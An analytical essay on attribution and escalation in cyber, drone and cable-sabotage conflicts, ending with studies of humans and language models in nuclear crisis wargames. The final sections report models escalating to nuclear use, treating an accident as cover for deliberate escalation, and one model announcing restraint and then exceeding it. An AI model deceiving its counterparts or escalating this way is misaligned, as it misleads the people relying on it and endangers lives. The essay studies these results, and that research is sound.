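AI weakens some of the best clues to the people behind an attack. A language model can write fluent messages in any language and produce code without a programmer's personal quirks. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written most of one of the destructive scripts used in December 2025. The script had no distinctive features, so the investigators could not use it for attribution. In the earlier example, A and B would have been equally likely to produce such a script, so the probability would have stayed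 at 50 per cent. An automated system can also work through the night, which removes the pattern of office hours and lunch breaks.

Imitation may become a greater problem than anonymity. An attacker could ask a model to write code in the style of a rival's known programs, which would make false flags like Olympic Destroyer's easier to produce and more consistent. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists the loss of confident attribution among four ways AI could cause deterrence to fail.

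The Polish case suggests that this is too pessimistic for now, because investigators still connected the attack to a known group through its servers. Attackers who use a commercial AI service also create a new kind of evidence, because the provider may hold their instructions, account details and times of use. Anthropic discovered a largely automated Chinese espionage campaign this way in 2025. A provider may see what intruders asked for and which other targets they considered, in addition to the activity inside a victim's network that a conventional investigator sees.

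CNAS's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) notes that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on the company's own platform, and that the American government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities. Attackers can avoid providers by running a freely downloadable model on their own machines, or use stolen accounts, which would lead investigators to an innocent customer. Provider logs are therefore likely to reveal careless attackers and those who need the most powerful commercial models. The logs may help identify machines and operators, but probably not who gave the order, because an operator has no reason to tell the model.

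### An independent attribution body

Outsiders find it hard to accept accusations that rest on secret evidence. Edwards and colleagues recall that many security experts doubted the FBI's case against North Korea over the Sony hack until it released more details. In 2017, Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate attacks by states. The same year, RAND researchers proposed a global consortium of technical experts and companies, with no governments as members, that would publish its findings and methods.

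Such a body could make it harder for a guilty state to dismiss an accusation as propaganda. It could also protect a state that was wrongly accused. If neutral experts had quickly shown that the North Korean record in Olympic Destroyer was forged, a hasty response against North Korea would have been harder to justify.

Experience with chemical weapons is moderately encouraging. In 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted, over Russian objections, to let it identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In their first report, in April 2020, its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. They named the units involved and inferred from the nature of the attacks that senior commanders had ordered them. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, but other governments had a firmer basis for judgment than a rival's accusation.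 Even with a treaty behind it, the inquiry took until three years after the attacks to report.

A cyber attribution body would have less evidence. Governments would hesitate to give it intercepts or the names of informants, and without these it would often be unable to determine who authorised an attack. Much of its evidence would come from companies, and most of the large ones depend on a home government for contracts and licences, so China, for example, would have reason to distrust an inquiry built on American companies' data.

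A more modest body could examine only the machines and code, and report how well the public evidence supports a government's claim about the organisation behind them. CERT Polska has made part of this work possible by uploading samples of the malware where any researcher can examine them for free. Outside experts could use the samples to test the disputed resemblance to Sandworm's tools without access to Polish intelligence. Their analysis would still take weeks, so it would be much more useful to a government deciding on sanctions than to one deciding whether to fire.

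## Response thresholds and escalation ladders

A government that knows who attacked it still has to decide whether the attack was serious enough to warrant a response. The attacker has usually already guessed what the government will decide, because a sub-threshold operation works only if the victim doesn't respond. Strategists of the 1960s thought rivals could often guess correctly, since some steps in a conflict are much harder to overlook than others.

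### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a former RAND physicist, described an escalation ladder of 44 rungs in *On Escalation* (1965). The lowest rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a state fires everything it has. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. Kahn called attacks on the main powers' own territory "central".

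| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the rival's homeland | Central war |
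| Military central wars | 32–38 | Disarming attack on nuclear forces | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm war | None |

The thresholds between groups of rungs limit escalation more than the steps within a group. Neighbouring rungs within a group often differ only in degree, so a government can climb one without its rival noticing. Crossing a threshold changes what each side believes the other is prepared to do, which gives both a reason to stop just below it.

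Kahn's escalation ladder includes deniable acts. Rung 8, "harassing acts of violence", includes bombs planted by unknown people, border raids and intrusive reconnaissance flights. Kahn added that such acts would belong on a much higher rung if they were large enough, but he did not say how large. Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", includes cases where a state uses a nuclear weapon and pretends it was an accident.

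Prospect notes that Kahn had earlier treated escalation as uncontrollable, and that the Cuban missile crisis then suggested leaders could manage a confrontation step by step. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that Cold War writing on escalation relied too heavily on the assumption of rational choice, which might not hold once someone had used a nuclear weapon. That problem concerns the upper half of the ladder. A simpler one arises near the bottom, where two governments may disagree about which rung a broken cable belongs on.

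### Limits that nobody negotiates

Schelling explained how rivals can settle on the same limit without talking. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they could not contact. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station had no special merit as a meeting place, but each person expected the other to think of it.

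Schelling argued that states at war find limits by looking for a line that the enemy will also notice. Rivers and borders serve well, and so do differences of kind. In the Second World War, the main European powers did not use poison gas on the battlefield. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas a rule allowing a little gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the United States did not bomb China, its opponents did not bomb American bases in Japan, and nobody used nuclear weapons. Although the smallest nuclear weapons do less damage than a large conventional air raid, zero is the only number of nuclear weapons that both sides would pick without discussion.

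Cyber operations, drones and sabotage offer few clear thresholds. Malicious code may pass through a dozen countries on its way to a target, and many undersea cables lie outside territorial waters, where a saboteur can reach them without crossing a border. The tools don't mark clear thresholds either. An intruder can use the same access to copy a network's files or wipe them, and a cargo ship can damage a cable with its ordinary anchor. The damage from such operations can range from nuisance to disaster, with no obvious stopping point in between. A state that could shut down a rival's power grid but chooses not to signals restraint only if the rival knows about the access.

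The American cyber strategists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that states have tacitly arrived at an "agreed competition" in cyberspace, in which they compete constantly but stay below the level of armed conflict. States have carried out thousands of intrusions without starting a war, which partly supports this view. But a wide range of hostile activity still falls below that level.

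### Thirty-six units of harm a year

Suppose a defender responds only to single acts that cause more than 10 units of harm. An attacker that causes 3 units a month never provokes a response, but causes 36 units in a year. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared this tactic to that of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and each step differs little from the one before.

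The defender could lower its threshold to 2 units, so that a 3-unit act would bring a response. But small accidents are much more common than large ones. Suppose accidents that look like possible attacks cause more than 10 units of harm once in ten years and more than 2 units four times a year, and that investigators mistake one in five of them for an attack. Under the old threshold, the defender would punish someone for an accident about once in fifty years. Under the new one, it would do so about four times in five years. The attacker could also cut each act to 1.9 units. At one act a month, the yearly harm would fall to about 23 units, but at two a month it would rise to about 46, more than before.

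A cumulative threshold stops an attacker from avoiding a response by keeping each act small. If the defender responds whenever one rival's acts total more than 10 units in any twelve months, a rival whose acts measure 3 units each exceeds the threshold with its fourth act in that period, at 12 units.

The difficulty moves to the counting. Suppose investigators are 80 per cent sure that the rival was behind each act. Three acts add up to only 9 units, so after four months the total exceeds 10 only if the rival committed all of them, and the chance of that is

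0.8⁴ = 0.41.

After five acts, the chance that at least four were the rival's is 74 per cent, and after six it is 90 per cent. A defender that wants to be more than 80 per cent sure, as in the earlier retaliation example, would have to wait for the sixth act and would by then have suffered 18 units of harm. These figures also hold only if the evidence about each act is independent. If every accusation depends on the same informant, further acts add much less certainty.

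The period over which the defender counts harm matters as much as the limit. This attacker does only 9 units of harm in any three months, so a defender that counts by the quarter would never respond. The defender also has to decide how many units to assign to an unarmed drone that lands in a field. When the defender does respond, other countries will see heavy retaliation for a 3-unit act, and the attacker can present that retaliation as aggression.

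International judges have also struggled to decide whether a series of incidents adds up to an armed attack. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice said it knew too little about a series of border incursions to decide whether they amounted to an armed attack, singly or together. In 2003 it considered a series of incidents that the United States blamed on Iran, including a missile strike on a tanker, and found that even together they did not seem to amount to an armed attack.

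### NATO's collective-defence clause

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force but need not. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Article 4 has a much lower threshold and lets any member call for consultations when it considers its security threatened.

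The North Atlantic Treaty does not define an armed attack. In NATO's *Brussels Summit Communique* (2021), the allies moved towards a cumulative threshold for cyber operations. They recognised that the impact of "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" could, "in certain circumstances", amount to an armed attack (quoted in The Register, 2021). They would decide case by case. In 2016 they had already said that they could invoke Article 5 over hybrid warfare, a loose term for campaigns that mix methods such as sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) lists "hybrid threats" among the pressures on the alliance.

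NATO has not published a limit above which attacks would trigger Article 5, or the period over which it would count them. Attackers therefore don't know what level to stay below. But the allies are left to argue about the limit during a crisis, when all of them must agree before they can invoke Article 5, and an attacker may reasonably bet that they won't agree. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in 2022, Albania considered asking NATO to invoke Article 5, decided against it and expelled Iran's diplomats.

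### Broken cables in the Baltic

In October 2023 a dragging anchor tore open the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. Investigators traced the damage to the *Newnew Polar Bear*, a Hong Kong-flagged container ship. A Chinese inquiry blamed a storm, though Hong Kong later charged the captain with criminal damage. In November 2024 two communication cables broke as a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yi Peng 3*, passed over them, and Swedish accident investigators could not establish whether the damage was deliberate. After another cable broke in January 2025, Swedish prosecutors concluded that a ship, the *Vezhen*, had accidentally damaged it with its anchor.

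The best-documented case of that period is the *Eagle S*, a tanker in Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing ships with obscure owners that carry sanctioned Russian oil. On 25 December 2024, Finnish authorities learned that the Estlink 2 power cable to Estonia had failed, and called the ship at 15:20. The crew said both anchors were up. According to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*, the ship then continued for about 90 kilometres with its port anchor on the seabed and cut four more cables, until armed Finnish units landed on it by helicopter. Estlink 2 was out of service for about six months, and the cable's owners want about €105 million from three of the ship's officers.

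Prosecutors accused the officers of knowingly neglecting a worn-out anchor winch, not of cutting the cables on purpose. According to Helsinki District Court's *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the court dismissed the case after finding that the anchor fell because its fastening failed. That made the event an "incident of navigation" under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so only the courts of the ship's flag state, the Cook Islands, or of the officers' home countries, Georgia and India, could try them.

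The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed this decision on 27 August 2026 and sent the case back to the District Court. It accepted that the anchor's fall could have been an accident. But according to the summary in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, it held that dragging the anchor for three more hours after the authorities' call could not have been accidental. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes a trial as unlikely, because the officers have gone home. Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026) reported in late October that the Supreme Court had received a request for leave to appeal.

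The ruling may be useful outside court, because it creates something like one of Schelling's conspicuous lines. A coastguard cannot see why an anchor fell, but the coastguard and the crew both know when the ship was called. What the crew does after that call is much better evidence of intent than the damage itself.

A later case shows the value of such evidence. On 31 December 2025 the cargo ship *Fitburg*, bound from St Petersburg to Israel, dragged part of its anchor gear along the seabed for about 130 kilometres, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaging two of the cables. In November 2026 the District Court found its Russian captain and Azerbaijani boatswain guilty of aggravated sabotage. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the court found the anchor's locking mechanism worked, that someone had lowered the anchor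 before the ship left Russian waters, and that the ship kept going for about two hours after Finland first made contact. The court concluded that the act was meant to do society as much harm as possible, and that only chance had limited the damage. The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain will appeal, according to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026).

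Even the *Fitburg* judgment does not attribute the damage to the Russian government. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered, and the reported findings do not identify anyone ashore who did. Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told The Record in August that their governments were increasingly confident that the cable breaks were accidents. The verdict is a strong reason to doubt that explanation in the *Fitburg* case, but not in every case.

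A government applying a cumulative threshold in early 2025 might have counted every break in a Baltic undersea cable or pipeline since 2023 against Russia and retaliated. On present evidence, at least one of those breaks was an accident and several others probably were. NATO instead began a patrol called Baltic Sentry in January 2025, with ships, aircraft and naval drones. Patrols punish nobody, so the allies could start them without settling who was to blame.

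### Drones over Poland

Drones began crossing into Poland at about 23:30 on 9 September 2025, during a Russian air attack on Ukraine, and continued until about 06:30 the next morning. The Polish government counted 21 at the time. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three, according to *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (Liang, 2025). Wreckage showed that the drones were Russian, probably Gerberas, which are cheap aircraft that can serve as decoys or carry explosives. Russia denied aiming at Poland and implied that its drones could not fly that far. The head of the Belarusian general staff said Russian and Ukrainian jamming had sent them off course.

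Poland asked for Article 4 consultations, and the allies met the same day. On 12 September they announced Eastern Sentry, a mission to strengthen air defence along the alliance's eastern edge. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, called the incursion "reckless" whatever the motive. He also described it as the largest concentration of airspace violations the alliance had seen (NATO, 2025). Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the allies had decided such a provocation could not "go unanswered" (Polish government, *Eastern Sentry*, 2025). On Kahn's ladder, the drone incursion would belong around rung 8 and the allied reply, a show of force, on rung 5.

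Military prosecutors in Lublin spent a year investigating the drones that entered Poland in September 2025, then closed the case. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that they found more than 30 drones in 27 places, one of them 300 kilometres from the Belarusian border. They traced the launches to mobile platforms in three Russian regions and in occupied Ukraine, but could not establish who had ordered or directed the attack. Most of the drones were unarmed. The newspaper's sources say investigators lean towards the view that Russia wanted to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles, but the official finding on motive is secret.

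Poland therefore knew within hours whose drones they were, but there is still no public answer about intent. It could act anyway because a border is a clear line and shooting down an unmanned aircraft kills nobody aboard. A low threshold for responding is much easier to defend when the response targets the object rather than the state behind it. Tusk said later that month that Poland would shoot down objects that clearly violated its airspace but would think twice in less clear cases.

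It can still cause damage on the ground. A missile from a Dutch F-35 destroyed a house in the village of Wyryki, and other missiles missed their targets and hit a farm plot and a wood. Prosecutors found that the Polish forces and the Dutch pilot had acted properly.

### Minor operations that resemble nuclear preparations

An attacker can also badly misjudge which rung its attack is on. This can happen through entanglement, where nuclear and non-nuclear forces share sensors, networks or bases. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), Acton points out that American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and help missile defences to intercept them. An opponent in a conventional war might disable the satellites only to get its conventional missiles through. Washington would lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and might conclude that one was coming.

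A cyber operation below the level of war could come close to a declared nuclear threshold even if its planners think of it as espionage. A spy who breaks into a military communications network to read messages may also gain the ability to shut it down. If the network also carries nuclear orders, its owner may find the intruder long before learning what the intruder wanted. The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might consider nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which it said included attacks on warning and command systems.

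This is worse than an ordinary scare because the same fault can both raise leaders' estimate of the chance of attack and lower the limit above which they would strike first. In the earlier calculation, they wait as long as their estimate is below 0.2. Suppose they start at 0.05, and an unexplained fault then blinds some of their satellites. Suspicion raises their estimate to 0.15. Having less warning also means an enemy's first strike would do more damage, which lowers the limit to 0.1. Striking first now looks sensible, though neither change alone would have made it so.

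In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radar sites, and American officials told reporters they had raised concerns with Kyiv. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy bombers, some of them nuclear-capable, at bases deep inside Russia. Russia responded to both with conventional attacks, which is somewhat reassuring. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. Russia would find the same attacks much harder to interpret if they came from an unknown source during a crisis with Washington.

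### Deniability as restraint

Deniability can also keep a conflict small. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes tacitly cooperate to hide their fighting. Soviet pilots fought American ones over Korea from late 1950 in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings, and their commanders kept them away from the front to avoid capture. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio, but Washington said nothing because an angry public might have demanded a wider war.

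Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argue in *Grey Is the New Black* (2018) that covert action has rarely been plausibly deniable, and that leaders often benefit from refusing to acknowledge acts that everyone attributes to them. Israel bombed Syria's unfinished reactor in 2007 but did not confirm it until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria to stay silent too.

Carson's mechanism works only if the victim's leaders know the truth and the people who might push them into war do not. Governments controlled most of the evidence during the Korean War, but now private security companies publish their findings on malicious code, anyone can track ships online, and Polish villagers found the drones themselves. A government cannot quietly overlook an attack that its voters have already seen, especially one that kills many people, as the incendiary parcels of 2024 might have done if they had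 ignited aboard a cargo aircraft.

Staying silent is the more dangerous mistake when the victim's leaders do not know who attacked them, because they may blame the wrong state or, after a fault in a warning system, assume the worst about the right one. Unlike American officers in Korea, who could tell that the Soviet pilots were staying within limits, a government that has found unexplained code in its command network cannot tell what limits, if any, the intruder has accepted.

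The attacker also learns from the victim's silence. A state that does 3 units of harm in January and hears no complaint will probably take this as permission to continue in February. A victim that kept quiet to prevent a crisis may find by autumn that it has absorbed 27 units of harm and that its rival regards the practice as normal.

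## Evidence on escalation from records, wargames and AI simulations

A victim may stay silent out of fear, doubt or policy, and outsiders rarely know which. To learn how governments decide, researchers have counted real incidents and presented hypothetical ones to members of the public, military officers and language models (the AI systems behind chatbots).

### The cyber record

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, two American political scientists, used public sources to list cyber operations between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found about 110 incidents, involving only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals they examined. Most did little damage, and military retaliation was very rare. Later versions of the list cover more years and show much the same pattern. Because the list relies on public sources, it misses a lot, including operations that both sides kept secret and any covert responses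 to them.

The exception usually cited is Israel's May 2019 bombing of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the bombing provides little evidence about whether a cyberattack can start a fight.

Researchers disagree about why force is so rare. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare, their effects are uncertain and often temporary, and secrecy lets both sides play them down. An article in War on the Rocks adds that low destructiveness can make an operation seem less risky to carry out as well as less harmful to suffer, so it may encourage attacks even as it discourages retaliation.

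Weak effects can include large financial losses. The American government estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, but it caused no known deaths and nobody responded with force.

Uncertainty about who attacked explains less of the restraint. In all six cases in the earlier table of accusations, governments eventually named the attacker and still did not use force. The delay may have mattered, since a government that takes 233 days to name the attacker is no longer in the middle of a crisis.

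Some cases fit well with deliberate restraint. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) treats the episode as an example of limited retaliation.

Luck may also have played a part. Suppose that each of 110 incidents had a 1 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance that none of them did would be

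0.99¹¹⁰ = 0.33,

so a peaceful record is quite compatible with a risk of that size. If the risk were 3 per cent, the chance of a peaceful record would fall below 4 per cent. Luck could therefore hide a small risk per incident, but probably not a large one.

This calculation treats all incidents alike, and most of them happened when the rivals were not close to war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, notes that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a militarised crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. It advises policymakers to temper or abandon the hope that cyber operations would offer a way out of such a crisis. The record is good evidence that Russia can break into a ministry's email without starting a war, but much weaker evidence of what would follow an intrusion into a missile warning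 network while both sides' forces are on alert.

### Deaths and anger

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that did varying amounts of damage. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when it did the same damage as a physical one. This suggests that the public sees a line, of the kind Schelling described, between cyber and physical attacks. But the survey covered ordinary citizens, and leaders in a crisis have to consider more than public opinion.

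Ryan Shandler and colleagues later found a limit to this tolerance. They showed television news reports of invented terrorist attacks, some of them cyberattacks, to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained the reaction better than anxiety did. People might respond more cautiously to an attack by a powerful state than to one by terrorists.

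Deaths also seem to affect how a state responds to losing an aircraft. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise an American commander after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that its crew of four had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the others did.

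The sample of seven teams is tiny, but the split between them is unlikely to be due to chance. If three teams would have chosen strikes whether or not the aircraft was crewed, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed-aircraft scenario to exactly those three is one in 35. A survey of 158 American officers supported the result. They favoured stronger retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

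The drone teams responded to the attack by proposing fighter escorts, threats of sanctions and a show of force, but one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Such restraint may encourage attacks on drones. In a further game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation.

MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". Poland's downing of Russian drones in September 2025 fits this view, since Russia did not retaliate for their loss. But the wargames concern a state that loses a drone, and a state attacked by one may respond differently. After a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq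 and Syria.

Cyber operations may give leaders another way to respond without killing anyone. *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) concludes from simulations and surveys that such operations offer "a valuable escalatory offramp". *How cyber operations can reduce escalation pressures* (Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt, 2024) uses an experimental wargame to study how players react to cyber provocations and what they do when they can respond with cyber operations. It argues that having this option can ease the pressure to use force.

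A player who chooses a cyber response over an air strike evidently considers the cyber response milder. That is not evidence that a real rival would agree, especially if the rival found the intruder in a network that also served its nuclear forces.

### An exploit against nuclear command

The most worrying evidence from human players concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings and launch orders. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years' professional experience.

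Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state facing an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region. In the second, it invaded and considered using nuclear weapons. Some teams had a cyber exploit that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither.

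The earlier calculation of when to strike first suggests that the exploit and the vulnerability should be equally dangerous. An exploit lowers *a*, the loss from striking first, because the rival may be unable to retaliate. A vulnerability raises *b*, the loss from waiting and being struck first. With the earlier figures, halving *a* cuts the limit from 0.2 to 0.1, just as doubling *b* did.

The players did not behave that way. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21 per cent of the teams with only the exploit used them, as did 11 per cent of those with both the exploit and the vulnerability, but no team without an exploit did. Many players on the vulnerable teams said the vulnerability made them more cautious because they doubted their own weapons would work. The simple calculation leaves out this doubt. A government unsure whether its launch orders will get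 through cannot count on a successful first strike either, so *a* rises along with *b*.

Some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate retaliation, and so accepted a higher risk of an accidental launch.

The exploit made players bolder in other ways too. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those relied on a cyber exploit. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without the exploit included one in their plans anyway. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, hedged language, but players tended to trust their own weapon and play down the rival's.

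Fear of the rival's exploit restrained teams only at first. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams that had an exploit but were not vulnerable to one used it, about twice the share among teams that were also vulnerable. By the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that were not vulnerable and 92 per cent of those that were used it. Some of the vulnerable teams wanted to act before their rival did.

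Only 9 per cent of teams, about ten at most, chose nuclear use in the second scenario, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent reflects only a few decisions. The teams had no live opponent, and their choices in the first scenario did not affect the second. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one would probably be; it could work so well only against a highly centralised network with few backups. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) develops this point, arguing that centralised command networks are more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

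Differences between the scenarios explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the finding that cyber options calm a crisis. Players in both games regarded cyber operations as mild, and many who used the exploit against nuclear command called it less escalatory, partly because the victim might not trace it. This belief keeps violence down when the alternative is an air strike, but it can lead a cabinet that thinks it is showing restraint to begin a disarming attack when the target is the rival's ability to launch nuclear weapons.

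### Language models as national leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test of escalation by language models in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), eight "nation agents", each with its own history, went through a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. Games began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, whatever the starting point, and their later escalation followed no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.

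The 2025 paper also reran the game with two simple, non-technical changes, and escalation fell substantially. The first result therefore depended heavily on the set-up.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a more demanding game. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

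At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more severe one, to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

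Only the side that had an accident knew it was accidental. Some models reasoned that their rival would now think them reckless, which would give them cover for a deliberate escalation.

Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival. Because the stakes changed along with the deadlines, the games cannot fully separate their effects.

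### Why the AI results differ

Two studies from August 2026 reached nearly opposite results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, the models chose how far a state should escalate, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use. They chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers, but a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

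*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a state on the last move of a strategy game. The state had nuclear weapons and its rival did not, so a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. Four of the models recommended launching at least 83 per cent of the time in every version, including those where the state was already certain to win.

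GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so the contrast cannot come only from the choice of models.

| Study | Task | Reward for force | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state against another model for up to 40 turns | Could win the game, but the rival could strike back | Tactical weapons in 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a written scenario | None, as nobody wins | Less than 2% of answers |
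| Touchent | Choose the final move against a rival without nuclear weapons | Certain victory | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap is a matter of counting. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing on each turn, which makes 32 choices. Even if each choice carried only a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

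1 − 0.98³² = 0.48.

That is half of Payne's 95 per cent. Much of the rest probably comes from the rules. Payne's games always had a winner, and some prompts included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Touchent wrote in the prompt that the adviser's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. When Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, outside a game, several models refused to answer.

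Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model launches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when its side was winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to write all analysis in English, the launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. With an English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. In Japanese, the model often brought up the moral cost of a strike, which the prompt had not mentioned.

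The benchmark has the opposite weakness, in that it may make models look calmer than they would be in a long contest. A model answering a single question has no rival to outdo and no earlier threat to carry out. The options also leave out conditional offers and private messages. When models could reject every option in a small sample of the escalation questions, they did so 19 per cent of the time.

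Findings on communication also conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), letting models communicate reduced conflict by 22.5 points. In Payne's games, models could announce their intentions every turn. Claude used these announcements to build trust while the stakes were low, then went further than it had announced once they were high. Human governments can also use communication to reduce conflict or to deceive, so a study that allows it has to specify what the players gain by lying.

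### Stand-ins for governments, and advisers to them

Payne's 95 per cent cannot fairly be compared with the 9 per cent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in Schneider's second scenario, because those teams made only one plan and had no opponent to beat. A fair test gives people and models the same crisis. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, played by 214 national security experts and by simulated teams of language models. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but could be more aggressive and changed their answers more when the scenario changed. The scenario had no nuclear options, so it leaves open the largest question, whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

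There are good reasons to expect models to behave differently from people. Models learn from text, which includes decades of Cold War writing about usable nuclear weapons, and they have no cities to lose. Payne suggests that the human taboo on nuclear use may depend partly on fear, which models lack. Payne also raises the possibility that the taboo could still break under enough pressure, since people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years. The models' games cannot settle this, because a model's use of nuclear weapons to win a simulated border dispute is weak evidence of what a prime minister would do.

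An AI simulation is much more informative about what the model might recommend to a prime minister, because it tests the adviser itself rather than a substitute. A military version with its own instructions and documents could still behave differently. Developers replace models within months, so each version needs its own test.

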